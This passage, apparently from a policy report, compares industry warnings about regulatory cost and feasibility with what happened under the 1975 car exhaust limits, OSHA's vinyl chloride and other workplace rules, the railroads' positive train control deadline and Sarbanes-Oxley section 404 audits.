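The four American companies appealed, and on 10 February 1973 the D.C. Circuit sent the decision back to the EPA. The court rejected the industry's broadest argument, that "available" technology meant technology that existed in 1972. Engineers could keep improving a design during the two years of preparation before production, so the EPA was entitled to forecast what technology would be available. The judges also accepted that the limits might leave buyers with fewer models and engines, as long as the industry could still meet basic demand for new cars.

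The court assigned the burden of proof according to who held the information. The companies had the test data, so they had to present evidence that they could not comply, and they did so by showing that no car had met the limits for 50,000 miles. They had to show only that their case was more likely true than not, not that it was nearly certain. The EPA had devised the forecasting method, so it then had to show that the method was reliable enough to outweigh the tests. The court found that the EPA had not shown this, because it had left assumptions unexplained, departed from the Academy's methods and given no margin of error.

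The judges set the standard of proof partly by asking which mistake would do more harm. George Allen, an EPA official on the hearing panel, had argued against granting the extra year. He reasoned that the agency could still relax the limits if nobody could meet them in 1975, but could not get the year back if it granted the delay and the technology turned out to exist.

The court answered that a late relaxation would put the best-prepared company at a disadvantage. Ford appeared to be ahead of GM. If Ford equipped its factories for the strict limits and the EPA then relaxed them because GM was not ready, Ford would have paid for equipment that made its cars perform worse than its rivals'. The Academy expected a one-year suspension to have only a small effect on total pollution, because 1974 cars would already emit 80% less hydrocarbon and 69% less carbon monoxide than uncontrolled ones. Strict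 limits might even increase pollution for a time if drivers disliked the new cars and kept their old ones. The court concluded that wrongly refusing the suspension was riskier than wrongly granting it.

This conclusion applied to a single one-year delay followed by a firm deadline. The judges wrote that their ruling did not support further suspensions and that Congress had meant the 1976 standard to be absolute. They did not order a suspension, because Ruckelshaus had made no findings on good faith and had barely addressed the public interest. He had 60 days to decide again. Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the result but doubted that judges could assess deterioration factors at all. He would have required the EPA to let its critics challenge its methods before it made a decision.

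### The Academy, Honda and the test cars

Both sides could quote the National Academy of Sciences. It reported in January 1972 that the necessary technology was "not available at this time", but also that the larger companies might be able to produce qualifying cars if owners could replace the catalyst, fuel had very little lead (which disables catalysts), and regulators averaged the results across cars. The Academy was not fully independent of the industry. Senator Thomas Eagleton complained at the March 1972 hearing that the carmakers were relying on the Academy's report while the Academy had relied on the carmakers' data.

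Better data were hard to find because the settlement of the 1969 conspiracy case barred carmakers from sharing research on emission controls. The historian Lee Vinsel, in *Establishing the State of the Art*, describes the result as an information vacuum, and the EPA had to use its hearings to find out what was technically possible.

By February 1973 the Academy was more optimistic. It expected cars with catalysts to pass the EPA's certification tests and thought the industry could build enough of them to meet demand. It still doubted that the cars would stay within the limits in everyday use, and a majority of its committee considered a one-year suspension "prudent".

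The clearest evidence that the 1975 limits could be met came from Japan. Honda had redesigned the combustion chamber so that the engine itself produced less pollution, and every Honda the EPA tested met the limits easily. Honda also reported that a converted Chevrolet Vega had passed and used less fuel than before. Toyo Kogyo, the maker of Mazdas, met the limits with a rotary engine, though that engine used 15 to 17% more fuel than a conventional one.

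These results disproved the claim that no petrol engine could meet the 1975 limits, but American carmakers could not copy the engines in time. Ruckelshaus estimated that the other manufacturers would need well over five years to convert their factories to Honda's system, and Honda did not think any American car could have it by 1975. The tests Honda passed also did not cover the 1976 nitrogen oxide limit, which proved much harder to meet.

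The test results from GM's own cars were more awkward for the company. By March 1973, six cars from its latest test fleet had completed 50,000 miles. Three still met the 1975 limits at the end, and two more came close. In May 1972, no manufacturer had yet run a car that met the limits for the full 50,000 miles. A GM witness told the EPA that the company was "on a very steep learning curve".

### The one-year delay

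Ruckelshaus published his second decision on 11 April 1973. This time his staff analysed each company's engine families separately and ran about 250,000 simulated calculations to allow for variation between cars and between tests. They then reported only what they could predict with 95% confidence:

| Company | Share of sales that could pass certification |
|---|---|
| General Motors | at least 93% |
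| Ford | 55% |
| American Motors | 26% |
| International Harvester | 26% |
| Chrysler | none |
| Whole industry | at least 66% |

Ruckelshaus did not think 66% was enough to meet basic demand. But he gave more weight to the risk that production would break down. The industry would need more than ten million catalysts in the first year and had almost no experience of making or installing them. To keep to the schedule, companies had ordered tools while the design was still changing and had not tried the catalysts on a few models first, as they usually would.

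He wrote that he might have discounted these warnings if they had come only from carmakers, who had an obvious interest in giving them. But two suppliers of catalysts and their components, Walker Manufacturing and W. R. Grace, also foresaw production problems, even though a delay would reduce their sales. Four other suppliers were more confident about their own factories, but none disputed that the process as a whole might go wrong.

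He suspended the limits for one year and set interim limits of 1.5 grams of hydrocarbons and 15 grams of carbon monoxide, about half of what 1974 cars were allowed. He set stricter limits for California, which had about a tenth of national sales, and expected them to require catalysts on every new passenger car there. Each company would have to learn to build catalyst cars across its range, but in numbers small enough that a failure would not halt the industry. He argued that a single stricter national limit would have worked less well, because the least advanced companies might have had to put catalysts on most of their cars and the leaders on hardly any.

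Chrysler was the least advanced. In each year since the Act, it had spent between a sixth and a tenth as much on emission control as GM or Ford, and about a third as much per dollar of sales. Ruckelshaus wrote that he was "seriously troubled" by this. Engelhard, a supplier, testified that Chrysler had turned down its catalysts partly because Engelhard had spoken too confidently about them at the 1972 hearings. Chrysler instead chose a supplier whose catalysts it had never tested in a vehicle. If suppliers risk losing customers by contradicting them, fewer will tell a regulator that a deadline is achievable.

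### Which warnings came true

The limits arrived on very different dates, as the record in Chen and colleagues shows.

| Pollutant | Limit in grams per mile | Original model year | Model year it took effect | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 | 5 years |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981, with waivers | 6 years |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 1994 | 18 years |

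The waivers let about a third of petrol cars in model years 1981 and 1982 emit up to 7 grams of carbon monoxide, so the full limit did not apply to every car until 1983.

The shutdown never happened, even though almost all carmakers adopted catalytic converters for model year 1975. The EPA had expected most models outside California to meet the interim limits without them. Starkman's fear that a rapid introduction could stop GM's production was therefore too pessimistic, though he had said only that a stoppage was conceivable. Iacocca's warning is harder to judge, because it concerned the original limits, which the EPA suspended before they applied. It was never a very plausible forecast of what the government would do. The D.C. Circuit observed that the EPA could in theory close the industry but would "undoubtedly" never do so, since about one American job in seven depended on car production.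 Muskie had said during the debate on the bill that he expected Congress to intervene before that happened.

The missed dates do not prove that Cole and Starkman were right about 1975, because no company had to meet the limits once the EPA had suspended them. The EPA's forecast of April 1973 is the best substitute for a test, and it suggests that GM was probably wrong about certification, at least for most of its cars. It is unknown whether GM could have mass-produced those cars without serious trouble. Chrysler might well have missed the deadline, but it spent too little to be a good example of a company that tried and failed.

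The interim limits in force in 1975 were also close to what GM had said in 1970 that it could do. By the percentages in Cole's letter, the limits GM expected to meet would have allowed 2.5 times as much hydrocarbon and 5.6 times as much carbon monoxide as the Act. The interim limits allowed 3.7 and 4.4 times as much. The comparison is rough because the official test changed in the meantime.

The industry's case was strongest on nitrogen oxides. In 1977 Congress loosened that limit from 0.4 grams to 1.0 gram and delayed it until 1981. Manufacturers met it with a different technology from the 1975 converters, which treated only hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. They used three-way catalysts, which treat all three pollutants at once, together with fuel injection and computer controls. The 18-year delay overstates how much time manufacturers needed for the engineering, because after 1977 federal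 law no longer required 0.4 grams, and the limits barely changed until Congress amended the Act again in 1990.

### Predicted and actual cost

In 1973 the Academy estimated that a 1975 car with a catalyst would cost about $160 more than a 1973 car, including $57 for the catalyst. The EPA broadly agreed. That $160 is worth roughly $650 in 2002 dollars. For 1981 cars, Chen and colleagues report later estimates of $875 to $1,350 per car, also in 2002 dollars. The later estimates cover the whole control system, which by then also had to meet a much stricter limit on nitrogen oxides, while the Academy's covered only the equipment added after 1973, so the gap does not by itself show that the Academy's figure was too low.

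Chen and colleagues conclude that regulators typically forecast costs that were too low and manufacturers forecast costs that were too high, with the manufacturers further off. In the wider studies of total costs, regulators usually overestimated. Showroom prices cannot show what the controls actually cost. One study they cite found that manufacturers absorbed the whole cost at first and passed on two-thirds of it the following year, and in some years average prices fell in some classes of car even as control costs rose.

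Forecasts of fuel use changed faster than any others. Donald Jensen of Ford told the Senate in 1972 that an experimental car fitted with every available device, which Ford called its "kitchen sink" car, had lost 27% of its fuel economy in early 1971. Two years later GM expected no loss from catalysts, and Chrysler estimated a loss of 3%, which it described as negligible. The later figures are measured against 1973 cars, which had already lost fuel economy to earlier controls, so the improvement was smaller than it looks. Even so, a lawmaker who relied on the 1971 result would have expected a loss that the companies had stopped predicting before the first catalyst car went on sale.

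GM also argued that the last part of the cut would cost more than it was worth. Starkman cited a government committee's estimate that the controls would cost $95.1 billion over a decade and bring benefits of $18.3 billion to $46.3 billion. Most of the cost came from the 0.4-gram limit on nitrogen oxides. That limit did not apply for another two decades, so nobody can compare the estimate with what happened.

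### Whether the delays helped

The case for the first delay is fairly good. It did little harm to air quality, and it came with interim limits that forced every company to start building cars with catalysts. Later steps followed the same pattern. According to a 1977 account in the Congressional Record, two American companies planned to try three-way catalysts on some of their 1978 California models before using them nationally. By then, all the American carmakers said they could meet the 1980 limits in a pending Senate bill. If Congress had kept the 1976 deadline for nitrogen oxides, companies might have had to invest in a worse technology. But this doesn't show that they needed every extra year they got.

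The later delays are harder to defend as a response to the original problem, because the reasons for them changed. When Ruckelshaus granted the first delay, Time reported that environmentalists feared Detroit would spend the extra year lobbying to weaken the law. President Gerald Ford (1975) recommended in *Statement by the President* that Congress change the exhaust provisions. In a briefing kept by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, his officials cited fuel efficiency and sulphates, a pollutant that catalysts can produce. A recession and high fuel prices had also made the EPA more cautious, according to another account in the Congressional Record. These were arguments about whether the limits' benefits outweighed their drawbacks, which a company could raise even if it had the technology ready.

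The final timetable also resembled the one the Act had replaced. Before 1970 the government had set exhaust goals for 1980, and Starkman told the Senate that the Act had in effect moved them up to 1975. Hydrocarbon emissions met the Act's limit in 1980 and carbon monoxide emissions in 1981. But the old goals had no legal force, and the industry had made slow progress before Congress set fixed dates. Without the 1975 deadline, it is quite possible that catalysts would have arrived later and the 1980 goals would have been missed too.

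## The workplace limit on vinyl chloride, 1974 to 1976

The American limit on vinyl chloride is a better test of industry warnings than the 1975 car exhaust limits, because OSHA kept the limit, a court upheld it and the industry had to comply. The EPA suspended the exhaust limits before anyone could test the carmakers' warnings. In 1974 plastics makers said OSHA's proposed vinyl chloride limit would shut their plants, and a study for their trade association estimated that a shutdown would eliminate up to 2.2 million jobs. The manufacturers met a somewhat looser limit within about 18 months, for roughly a quarter of the cost that OSHA's own consultant had predicted.

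### The deaths and the limit

Vinyl chloride is a gas that chemical companies make from chlorine and a hydrocarbon such as ethylene. They link its molecules into long chains to produce PVC, the plastic in many pipes, floors and electrical cables. The appeals court's ruling on the limit, *Society of the Plastics Industry, Inc. v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (Clark, 1975), describes three groups of firms. A few highly automated plants made the gas and employed about 1,500 people. Another 37 plants employed about 5,000 people and turned the gas into PVC in reactors that needed frequent cleaning. Fabricators employed thousands more and heated the PVC to shape it into products.

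In January 1974 B. F. Goodrich, the largest PVC producer, reported that three workers from its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of angiosarcoma of the liver, a rare cancer that struck no more than 20 to 30 people a year. Other companies soon reported cases, and the known deaths reached 13. A year before Goodrich's report, producers had learned that vinyl chloride gas caused liver tumours in rats at 250 parts per million (ppm) of air, but they did not tell NIOSH, the federal workplace health institute, for six months. In April 1974 an industry-funded study found the same cancer in mice at 50 ppm.

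The legal limit at the start of 1974 was 500 ppm. OSHA cut it to 50 ppm in April as an emergency measure and in May proposed a limit of "no detectable level", which in practice meant about 1 ppm or less. The final rule, published in October, allowed an average of 1 ppm over eight hours and peaks of up to 5 ppm for 15 minutes.

The drop from 500 ppm to 1 ppm overstates the change the plants had to make. OSHA's *Exposure to Vinyl Chloride* (1974) describes the old limit as a ceiling, whereas the new 1 ppm limit was an average. The permitted peak fell a hundredfold, to 5 ppm. Goodrich also testified that average exposure in several of its PVC plants was already down to 35 to 40 ppm early in 1974, and to 12 or 13 ppm by the summer hearings. Fabricators employed well over 95% of the exposed workers, and hardly anyone disputed that most fabricators could already meet 1 ppm, so the argument was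 about the plants that made the gas and the PVC.

### The forecast of a shutdown

The Society of the Plastics Industry, a trade association, hired the consultancy Arthur D. Little to estimate what would happen if the supply of vinyl chloride stopped. *Availability of Polyvinyl Chloride for Wire and Cable Threatened* (1974), an article in an electronics trade magazine, reports an estimated loss of 1.7 to 2.2 million jobs and of $65 billion to $90 billion a year in domestic production. The consultants used an input-output model, which records what each industry buys from the others, to trace the effects of a PVC shortage on builders, carmakers and other customers.

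The study assumed that every American PVC resin plant would shut immediately and that customers could replace very little of the plastic within a year. It calculated the effects of a shutdown but did not estimate how likely the rule was to cause one. The claim that the rule would cause a shutdown depended on the companies' own statements that they could not operate at "no detectable level".

Even before OSHA relaxed its proposal, a plant that missed the limit could have lawfully stayed open. Under the May draft, a plant still above the limit after installing all feasible controls would have had to give its workers respirators. Companies objected to respirators, but the final rule kept this fallback.

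The $90 billion was an estimate of the production that would be lost if the plants shut down. Comparing it with the roughly $250 million the industry later spent on compliance would be misleading, because that money was spent by plants that kept running. The industry was wrong that the plants would close. Since they stayed open, Arthur D. Little's estimate of the effects of a shutdown can't be checked.

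Some industry forecasts were much lower. The Cry Wolf Project, citing a later book, *Deceit and Denial*, attributes a prediction of at least 50,000 lost jobs to a representative of Hooker Chemical. The representative testified in July 1974 that Hooker could not keep its plants running and meet the proposed standard of "no detectable level", which was stricter than the final rule.

The companies may well have believed what they said. *Vinyl Chloride Safety Association Meeting* (1974), the notes of an industry meeting on 24 May 1974, records what several of them thought they could achieve. Conoco expected to average 10 ppm at one plant, Diamond Shamrock considered an average of 25 ppm acceptable, and Ethyl said it could not keep peaks below 50 ppm. At the hearings that summer, the trade association proposed an average of 10 ppm and a ceiling of 25 ppm from October 1976. This was about as strict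 as the most optimistic of those private estimates, which suggests the industry misjudged its abilities more than it concealed them.

### The consultant's estimate

OSHA hired its own consultant, Foster D. Snell, during the hearings. Snell also doubted that the producers could reach 1 ppm, though it did not predict that dependent industries would collapse. It put the lowest practical average at 2 to 5 ppm for plants making the gas and 10 to 15 ppm for plants making PVC. Goodrich, the largest producer, was already averaging 12 or 13 ppm in its PVC plants, so Snell's estimate for those plants was about what Goodrich had already achieved. Snell relied partly on surveys of the industry, according to the passage Clark quotes.

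Snell expected costs to climb steeply near the limit. It forecast that the price of vinyl chloride would rise from 7.41 cents a pound to 7.69 cents (about 4%) if plants had to reach 2 to 5 ppm, and to 12.71 cents (about 72%) if they had to reach "no detectable level".

The total came to around $1 billion for new equipment, replacement of lost production capacity and higher running costs, according to *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995). This report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on technology, compared OSHA's forecasts for eight rules with what happened. Outsiders had little chance to challenge the figure because OSHA invited comments on the final study on 13 September and closed the record on 25 September.

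OSHA adopted the 1 ppm limit despite its consultant's advice. It conceded that no producer had reached 1 ppm, but noted that none had installed every available control, and it called all the forecasts "essentially conjectural". It expected producers to reach 1 ppm eventually for most jobs, most of the time. The Second Circuit appeals court upheld the rule in January 1975. ELR's legal commentary *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld* observed that the court had dealt "almost cursorily" with whether the industry could comply. The D.C. Circuit had made the EPA defend its forecast for car exhausts in detail, but OSHA had no comparable forecast to defend. OSHA's judgement turned out to be right, though it had little direct evidence at the time.

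### The outcome

The producers fully complied within 18 months, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, although the rule allowed up to seven years. The trade association had asked for two years to reach a limit ten times as high. In a later survey, the companies reported spending $228 million to $278 million, while the consultant had estimated $1 billion. The consultant's estimate was far too high by the 25% test that Harrington and colleagues use.

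The evidence on closures is less precise. The review found that costs rose and the industry lost some production capacity, but only to a modest extent. It found little sign of strain on the industry's finances or its ability to supply customers. The predicted shutdown therefore did not happen. But the review's summary of the case does not give the number of closed plants or any figures for the price or output of PVC, so it does not show whether any plants closed or whether Snell's price forecast was accurate.

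A plant could also have "fully complied" while its air exceeded 1 ppm in places, because the rule allowed respirators where engineering controls fell short. A survey for NIOSH measured exposure at three plants that made the gas and seven that processed PVC. At two of the gas plants, some operators, loaders and laboratory technicians were exposed to more than 1 ppm, and one air sample contained almost 85 ppm. The samples may date from before the plants had finished their changes.

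### How the plants reduced exposure

Workers breathed vinyl chloride from several sources. The gas leaked from equipment and escaped when workers cleaned the reactors by hand. The reaction that makes PVC also leaves some gas unreacted. Part of this stayed trapped in the plastic and escaped when fabricators heated the plastic.

Producers closed leaks, improved ventilation, automated some of the work and changed the design and chemistry of their reactors. OSHA had expected most of these changes, but it had not foreseen a new "stripping" process that came on the market within a year of the rule. Stripping drives unreacted vinyl chloride gas out of the plastic, typically with steam, before the plastic leaves the plant. The producer can then reuse the gas, and fabricators receive plastic that releases less of it.

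The new production processes also raised productivity, made better use of raw materials and largely ended the cleaning of reactors by hand. Their developers earned money by licensing them to other companies. American plants produced about 5.2 billion pounds of vinyl chloride a year, so at the 1974 price each 1% of output recovered as gas was worth about $3.9 million a year. These savings could offset part of a bill of $228 million to $278 million, but would take many years to cover all of it.

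Most of the reduction in exposure came from measures that people had already discussed at the hearings, and forecasters seem to have underestimated how much those measures could achieve together. No plant had tried all of them, and Firestone, a producer, pointed out that nobody could accurately predict the improvement until plants had made the changes. Forecasters also could hardly have estimated the cost of stripping, a process that nobody had yet sold, but this was a less important reason for their error. By April 1978, PVC plants had enough experience for NIOSH (1978) to document the controls that worked.

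### How typical the case was

Vinyl chloride had the largest overestimate among the rules in the Office of Technology Assessment's review that firms actually obeyed.

| Rule and industry studied | Spending compared with the forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride, 1974 (producers) | about a quarter | full compliance in 18 months |
| Cotton dust, 1978 (textiles) | about a third | firms complied as they modernised |
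| Lead, 1978 (recycling smelters) | less than a fifth | most plants still far above the limit in 1994 |
| Ethylene oxide, 1984 (hospitals) | somewhat more | most complied within 18 months |
| Formaldehyde, 1987 (foundries) | about half | firms complied, few closed because of the rule |
| Grain dust, 1987 (elevators and mills) | unknown | few or no closures because of the rule |
| Power presses, 1988 (manufacturing) | almost none | firms did not adopt the newly permitted device |
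| Work platforms, 1989 (tall buildings) | savings well below forecast | fewer new buildings than expected |

Industry representatives had argued that six of the eight rules would be unworkable, all except those on power presses and work platforms. Firms complied with five of those six, all but the lead rule, without the serious economic damage that industry had predicted. The pattern therefore extends beyond vinyl chloride, even if the size of the error differs.

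Hospitals spent more than OSHA had forecast on controlling ethylene oxide, a gas they use to sterilise equipment, partly because about three-quarters of them cut exposure well below the legal limit. They worried about long-term health risks and future lawsuits. That extra spending is not part of the rule's incremental cost, so OSHA's estimate was more accurate than the total suggests.

The office acknowledged that the review's sample was not representative, because it included many of OSHA's most contentious rules. It argued that this strengthened the findings, since the burden should have been worst in those cases. That argument is reasonable for rules chosen because people feared them beforehand, but weaker for vinyl chloride, which the review calls a "classic" case and which had become famous largely because the warnings proved wrong. The office chose the power-press and work-platform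 rules more or less at random. In both cases OSHA was too optimistic, though about savings rather than the cost of a new restriction.

OSHA's lead rule was a similar gamble that failed. OSHA gave smelters that recycle old batteries five years to cut lead in the air from 200 to 50 micrograms per cubic metre, counting partly on new smelting technology. The only American smelter to use one of the new processes went bankrupt in the mid-1980s, and the other process was still not ready in 1994. By then most plants did not even meet the old limit. Many small smelters had closed, but the price of lead had collapsed and environmental rules had added to their costs, so the closures cannot all be blamed on OSHA. The review concluded that the industry would probably have shrunk much more if firms had spent what OSHA expected.

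The power-press rule failed for a different reason. It let manufacturers use a sensor that starts a press automatically once the worker's hands are clear, which had already worked well in western Europe. OSHA forecast savings of about $182 million a year against costs of $49 million to $77 million. But an independent body had to certify each system, and by 1994 none had agreed to do so because the fees did not justify the risk of being sued after an accident, so firms could not use the sensors. A law that requires outside audits of AI models could run into the same problem if auditors will not accept the liability.

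## Train control and Sarbanes-Oxley audits: two cases where the burden was real

OSHA's power-press rule stalled because no outside body would certify the equipment. Two later American laws also made companies depend on outsiders, and in both cases the industry's complaints were largely right. Railroads said they could not install an automatic braking system by the end of 2015, and the last of them finished five years late. Listed companies said checks on their financial controls would cost far more than the government expected, and the checks cost even more than the companies had forecast.

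### The railroads' 2015 deadline

Positive train control (PTC) is equipment that stops a train when its driver fails to. A computer on the locomotive tracks the train's position and speed, receives the state of signals and switches by radio, and calculates when the train must start to brake. If the driver ignores a warning, the computer applies the brakes. American accident investigators first recommended this kind of equipment half a century before the railroads finished installing PTC, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Chair DeFazio Statement on Railroads Meeting Deadline for Full PTC Implementation* (2020).

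Congress required railroads to install PTC in October 2008, a month after a commuter train in Los Angeles passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The Rail Safety Improvement Act set a deadline of 31 December 2015 for most major routes. AASHTO Journal's *PTC Technology in Place on Mandated Rail Lines* lists 41 railroads under the mandate: the seven largest freight companies, Amtrak, 28 commuter railroads and five smaller freight railroads.

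Doubts about the deadline came early, from government as well as the industry. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO (2010) recommended that the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the safety regulator, tell Congress by 2012 how likely the railroads were to finish on time and how to address the risks. By August 2013, only one of the four major freight railroads that GAO examined still expected to meet the deadline. By then, both the railroads' trade association and the FRA had reported that most railroads would miss it.

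In September 2015, three months before the deadline, GAO's *Positive Train Control* gave the expectations of 29 railroads:

| Expected position | Railroads |
|---|---|
| Finished one to five years late | 20 |
| No estimated date | 3 |
| Working on their own tracks by the deadline | 5 |
| Exempt because trains ran slowly | 1 |

The five that expected to be ready were four commuter railroads and one small freight railroad. They did not include the large freight company that had been on schedule in 2013. Ed Hamberger, the head of the trade association, told the magazine Progressive Railroading that freight railroads had always considered the deadline "not realistic".

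### Radio, antennas, software and other railroads' trains

Almost all the railroads added PTC to the signalling they already had. They needed computers on locomotives, devices beside the track, central servers and a radio network to connect them. The system could not stop a train until all these parts worked together, so the railroads could not finish until the slowest part was ready.

The 2008 law required a radio system but set aside no spectrum for it. The large freight railroads bought licences and shared them through a joint company. Commuter railroads often had to buy or lease spectrum in big cities, where other users already held most of it.

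The radio network also needed more than 20,000 antenna poles, many beside existing track. Federal law required a review of each pole's effect on historic and tribal sites, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, had no procedure for reviewing so many. In 2013 the FCC told the railroads to stop putting up poles, and it took about a year to arrange a faster review. Even a railroad that prepared its applications well had to wait for approval.

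Some of the technology was unfinished. In June 2013, GAO told Congress that the central servers, which pass vital information between locomotives and trackside signals, were still under development. Only a few companies made PTC equipment and software, and every railroad needed them at the same time. The MTA, which runs New York's commuter railroads, still listed late delivery of system software among its difficulties in 2020.

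Railroads also depended on each other to make PTC work, because American railroads regularly run trains on each other's tracks. One company's locomotives have to work with another's signals, and a railroad with a finished system still has to admit trains from a neighbour that may not have one. GAO warned that this could prevent even the five early finishers from operating fully with PTC.

More money would have shortened only some of these steps. Suppose a railroad needs three years to install equipment, four years to get its antennas approved and built, and then a year for testing. If it does the first two jobs at once, it finishes after five years. Doubling the installation crews might cut the three years to eighteen months, but the railroad would still need five years because of the antennas. A schedule is also more likely to slip when it depends on several uncertain steps. If five steps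 each have an independent 80% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all five do is only about 33%.

### How much of the delay the railroads controlled

The railroads did control when they placed orders, how many people they hired and whether their schedules were realistic, and some planned badly. *GAO*, a Transportation Today news article on commuter railroads' progress towards a later deadline in 2018, reports that the railroads' schedules did not reflect the FRA's estimates of how long the remaining stages took. Seven of the 19 risked failing to meet both that deadline's milestones and the conditions for a further extension.

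According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *GAO Report Confirms Need for Positive Train Control Deadline Extension*, GAO found in 2015 that the FRA's oversight was too weak to track the progress of individual railroads. The FRA's agreement that most would miss the deadline is therefore slightly weaker evidence than it seems. With better records, the FRA could have distinguished a railroad that was waiting for antennas from one that had started late.

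These causes overlapped, so nobody can say with much confidence how many of the five years were unavoidable. But all the large freight railroads missed the deadline, including the one that had been ahead, and independent auditors had documented obstacles outside the railroads' control years earlier. That is much better evidence than the carmakers had in 1972.

The railroads also warned that they would probably have to close major routes if Congress did not act, as Metro Magazine reported in 2015. This claim was weaker because trains could physically run without PTC, so any closure would have been a response to the legal risk of running them. Congress extended the deadline in October 2015, so we don't know whether the railroads would have closed the routes.

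The extension ran to the end of 2018, with up to two more years for railroads that met conditions such as installing the equipment, acquiring spectrum and starting tests. Most railroads needed the extra time. On 29 December 2020, two days before the final deadline, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that PTC was operating on all 57,536 required route miles. The agency had also certified that each system met the technical requirements.

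The railroads' 2015 forecasts were about right. They had expected to be one to five years late, and the slowest were five years late. This shows that most railroads could not have met the original deadline from where they stood in 2013, though it does not prove that the work needed twelve years, because companies rarely pay extra to finish before a legal deadline.

The cost record is less precise. In 2010 the FRA estimated that installing and running PTC for 20 years would cost roughly $9.5 billion to $13.2 billion, depending on the discount rate. The freight railroads alone later reported spending more than $10 billion. That figure excludes passenger railroads' spending and future maintenance, so the FRA's estimate was probably too low. The 25% test does not work here, because the FRA's total is a discounted sum over two decades and the railroads' is mostly the cost of installation. The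 FRA did expect the costs to far exceed the safety benefits, which it had valued at well under $1 billion, and it issued the rule because Congress had ordered it to.

### The SEC's $91,000 estimate

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 covers internal controls over financial reporting, the checks meant to keep errors and fraud out of a company's accounts, such as requiring a second person to approve every large payment. Section 404(a) requires managers to assess these controls every year and publish the result. Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to attest to that assessment.

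The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, wrote the rules for managers. In the final version, the SEC (2003) estimated that the rules would cost $1.24 billion a year, or about $91,000 per company. It assumed that the annual assessment would take an average of 383 hours. In most companies, staff would do three-quarters of this work at $200 an hour, and outside professionals would do the rest at $300. Most of the remaining cost was for a few hours of work on quarterly reports.

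The 383 hours were an average over three years. The SEC assumed that the work would fall by 75% after the first year, so if the first year took H hours, the average was:

(H + 0.25H + 0.25H) / 3 = 0.5H

The first year would therefore take twice the average, or 766 hours, and cost about $180,000.

The estimate left out the auditor's fee, although many commenters had said it might be substantial. It also left out indirect effects, such as companies deciding not to list their shares in the United States. Eight commenters had told the SEC that the figures in its earlier draft were far too low. Intel thought they were too low by a factor of at least 100. Few of the eight offered an alternative figure, and several were accounting firms that stood to earn fees from the work. The SEC raised its estimates, but they were still too low.

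### The first-year bills

Financial Executives International (FEI), an association of senior finance managers, surveyed companies before and after they complied with Sarbanes-Oxley. In January 2004 the companies expected to spend an average of $1.93 million each, and by July they expected $3.14 million. The actual first-year average was $4.36 million in a survey of 217 companies, according to Euromoney's *Survey finds SOx compliance costs exceed estimates*.

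The affected companies underestimated their own costs, even though they had an incentive to exaggerate them. The actual cost was 39% above the July forecast and more than double the January one, so both forecasts count as too low on the 25% test.

The SEC's $91,000 estimate measures something different from the totals critics often compare it with, such as $4.36 million, which is 48 times as large. Excluding $1.30 million in auditors' fees, the companies spent $3.06 million, about 17 times the SEC's implied first-year figure of about $180,000. The companies in the survey were also much larger than the average company covered by the rule, with average revenues of $5 billion.

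A survey by the consultancy CRA International allows a fairer comparison. According to Compliance Week, the survey found that first-year costs, including auditors' fees, were $7.3 million for companies with a market value above $700 million and $1.5 million for those worth between $75 million and $700 million. If auditors received half of the $1.5 million, a typical mid-sized company still spent about four times what the SEC had implied.

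In *About That $91,000*, the law professor Yoon-Ho Alex Lee defends the SEC. A federal paperwork law requires agencies to estimate the hours a new reporting duty will take. The $91,000 came from that estimate, so it excluded software, equipment and travel. Another law had required companies to maintain adequate controls since 1977, so on Lee's reading the SEC counted only the work of reporting on them. He notes that no critic has measured that narrower cost.

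Lee is right that most comparisons are unfair, but he concedes that the estimate was "useless" for nearly every purpose except getting the paperwork approved. The SEC had also included it in the cost-benefit section of its rule, which gave no other figure for the cost of section 404. In its 2012 guidance, the SEC warned staff not to use paperwork estimates in place of a proper economic analysis.

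The 1977 law also makes the cost of section 404 harder to estimate. It already required companies to have good controls, but some may have neglected them until section 404 forced managers to report on them. Economists at the SEC (2009) later called the repairs "deferred maintenance". If companies would not have made the repairs otherwise, the repairs are part of the incremental cost of section 404, and the better controls are part of its benefit. An estimate that assumes every company was already obeying the 1977 law leaves out both that cost and that benefit.

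The SEC's estimate was less far off for small companies. The 2009 study found a median cost of $111,000 before a 2007 reform and $162,000 after it among those that complied only with section 404(a). CFO magazine reported that the consultancy Lord & Benoit had found an even lower first-year average of $53,724, but the sample was only 29 small companies, and the consultancy specialised in helping such companies comply. Still, part of the SEC's mistake was to publish one average for companies of very different sizes. It had acknowledged that large companies would pay much more, and some of them had told it to expect thousands of hours of work.

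### Later years and the 2007 reform

Costs fell after the first year, but by less than the 75% the SEC had assumed. CRA International's survey suggested that they would drop by about 40% in the second year. FEI found a fall of 16.3%, to an average of $3.8 million, according to PLANSPONSOR's *SOX Compliance Costs Less in Second Year* (2006).

Part of the problem was the auditors' rulebook. The Act required auditors to attest to a company's controls but did not specify how much testing was enough. That was left to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress had created to supervise auditors. The board adopted its first standard for these audits in 2004, when the larger companies had to start complying. In 2007 the SEC's chairman told Congress that the approach was "too expensive for everyone" (Cox, 2007, *Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404*).

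The board replaced the standard that year. The new one let auditors concentrate on the controls where a failure could do the most damage, test less in small companies and rely more on work that others had done. Auditors also stopped auditing the managers' assessment process and tested only the controls. The SEC issued matching guidance for managers, and its *Amendments to Rules Regarding Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2007) confirmed that following the guidance was one acceptable way to comply. The amendments also defined a "material weakness", the type of fault that managers must disclose.

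The SEC's economists then surveyed companies about their costs in the years around the reform. These are the results for companies that needed an auditor's attestation:

| Cost per company | Year before | Year after | Expected for the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean total | $2.87 million | $2.33 million | $2.03 million |
| Median total | $1.19 million | $1.04 million | $905,000 |
| Mean fees for outside advisers | $438,000 | $311,000 | $222,000 |

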